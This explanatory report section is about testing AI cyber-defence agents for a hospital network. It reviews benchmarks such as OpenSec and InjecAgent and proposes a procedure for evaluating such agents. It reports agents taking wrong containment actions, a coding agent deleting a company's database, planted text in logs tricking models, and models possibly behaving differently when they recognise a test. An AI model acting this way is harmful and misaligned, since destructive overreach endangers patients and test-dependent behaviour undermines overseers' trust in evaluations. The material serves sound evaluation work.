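| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong action | Total score |
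|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 2.37 |

Barnes concludes that the models find the real threat but lack restraint. He rates Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longest and had the fewest episodes with a wrong action. Much of that advantage comes from acting in fewer episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong action in 72% of the episodes where it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2.

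The scoring makes such comparisons difficult. A model loses half a point for a wrong action, up to a limit, but there is no penalty for failing to contain the attack. This is how GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite taking a wrong action in nearly twice as many episodes. Every episode also contains an attack, so the test can't measure how often a model would isolate machines when there is none. At the hospital, where almost all sessions are harmless, that rate matters more than anything the 40 episodes measured.

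| Benchmark | Task | Origin of the attacks | Does it count damaging actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | Multiple-choice questions | Public malware and published reports | No |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Questions that require searching logs | Eight re-enacted attacks | No |
| BOTS v1 | Questions that require searching logs | Two attacks on a fictional company | No |
| OpenSec | Investigating and containing an attack | Fixed stages, with a language model as attacker | Wrong actions yes, missed attacks no |

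### Failures without an attacker

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, as when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. Kumar and colleagues used their Agent Incident Registry to check whether InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark, covers such failures. InjecAgent tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 ordinary tools with each of 62 attacks.

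The registry lists 12 surfaces, the kinds of system or component where something went wrong. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's cases to three of them: 434 to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. No cases matched the other nine, which include autonomous operations, the category closest to the hospital's defender. All 1,054 cases involve an attacker, so the benchmark covers none of the registry's 92 failures that happened without one.

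InjecAgent was built to test prompt injection, so its developers are not to blame for the gap, but a good score is not evidence of general safety. Another thousand combinations of tools and attacks would still not cover any failure like the PocketOS one.

Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its recovery from errors, without using any text from an attacker. The hospital could run a large backup at an unusual hour and see whether the defender mistakes it for data theft. It could switch off a ward's second computer before triggering a false alarm on the first. It could give the defender permission to disconnect a machine that should be exempt. It could also make the isolation command report an error after it has worked, and see whether the defender then isolates the neighbouring machines.

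The hospital should include more test cases for failures that could hurt a patient, even if the registry has only one example. It shouldn't base the number of cases of each kind on the registry's counts, because those depend on what people chose to disclose.

### What simulated networks leave out

Without simulated users, a defender that isolates too many machines can get an excellent score in a test, just as it can in training. Adding them helps, but they do only what their programmers thought of. They might switch a machine back on, but they won't start sharing a password after the defender has locked them out twice.

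Background work is just as important, because it causes most false alarms. Oesch and colleagues suggest a simple way to include it. The simulator contains artificial detectors, each with its own probabilities of noticing an attack and of raising a false alarm, and the defender sees their output rather than a list of the attacker's moves. The tester can then gradually raise the false-alarm probability and see where the defender starts to do more harm than good. In practice, though, false alarms come in clusters. A defender that copes well with 400 false alarms scattered over a month may still shut down a ward if an update triggers 400 in one morning.

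Oesch and colleagues also criticise the common practice of testing a defender in the environment it trained in, which they compare to testing on the training data. DARPA's CASTLE programme requires developers to show that their agents also work on part of an existing network. That is a much harder test, but passing it on one organisation's network doesn't show that the agent will work on another's.

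An active opponent looks for weaknesses, while a scripted attacker repeats the same steps whatever the defender does. The attacker in *OpenSec* had a little freedom and could plant misleading text in emails and logs. Crude instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted the incident led each model into a wrong move in 15% to 25% of cases. A human red team could do more if the hospital rewarded it for provoking the defender, for example with one point for stealing a file and five for tricking the defender into isolating an intensive-care computer, with a spare machine in its place.

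Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the UK AI Security Institute's replays did not rule this out. While building *OpenSec*, Barnes informally observed that the models were less likely to take any containment action when the logs and emails lacked realistic details about their origin. This suggests that a crude simulation can make a defender look more restrained than it is.

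The error can be large. Suppose a defender takes a harmful action in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the test cases. The test will then show a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the real one. Running more test cases narrows the confidence interval around 0.2% but does not correct the error.

Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested helps only if the model writes down everything that affects its decision. A more direct check is to compare how the defender behaves in the simulation and in shadow mode on the real network. If it recommends one isolation a day in simulated quiet periods and six a day in real ones, the simulation is unrepresentative, whether or not the model recognised that it was in one. This works for ordinary actions, but serious harm is too rare to compare this way.

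### A procedure for the hospital

The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **State the claim before the test.** The hospital and the vendor write down what the test should establish: "With these settings, version 4 stops at least 90% of stolen-password attacks before the intruder reaches a second machine, and recommends at most 25 needless isolations a month." If they choose the claim after seeing the results, the vendor can pick whichever measure looks best.

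2. **Choose the exposure.** The first half of the claim concerns attacks, so the hospital counts separate attacks and not the thousands of events that each one leaves in the logs. It hires six red teams, and each stages ten different attacks. The second half concerns time in service, so the hospital counts months of normal operation with all 5,000 workstations.

3. **Include quiet periods.** The defender runs in shadow mode for a month that includes a software update and the end-of-month accounts. Analysts investigate every isolation it recommends, including those that look obviously right, because an undetected intruder could be behind an alarm that seems false.

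4. **Score the damage from actions.** Shadow mode can't show this, so during the staged attacks the defender carries out its isolations on a few office computers and in a copy of a ward's network. The hospital records hours of lost service and delayed tasks separately from the damage done by the red teams. It then compares the total with two alternatives: leaving the network undefended, and asking an analyst first. Since nobody knows the exact cost of an isolation, the hospital repeats the comparison with a low, a middle and a high price.

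5. **Report intervals.** The defender stops 54 of the 60 attacks, or 90%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 95%. This doesn't support the claim of at least 90%, for which the defender could have missed only one attack. It recommends 12 needless isolations in the month, with an interval of about 6 to 21, which does support the claim of at most 25 in a month like the one tested. The hospital also publishes each team's result, because ten attacks by the same people resemble one another. If five teams had every attack stopped and the sixth got through six times out of ten, the average of 90% would hide a serious weakness.

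6. **List what the test left out.** For this test, the list would include intruders who know the defender's rules, attacks that don't begin with a stolen password, medical devices, a night when a ward's second computer is down, and any harm that appears after the month ends. It should also name the changes that require a new test, such as an update to the defender or a new model behind the same name.
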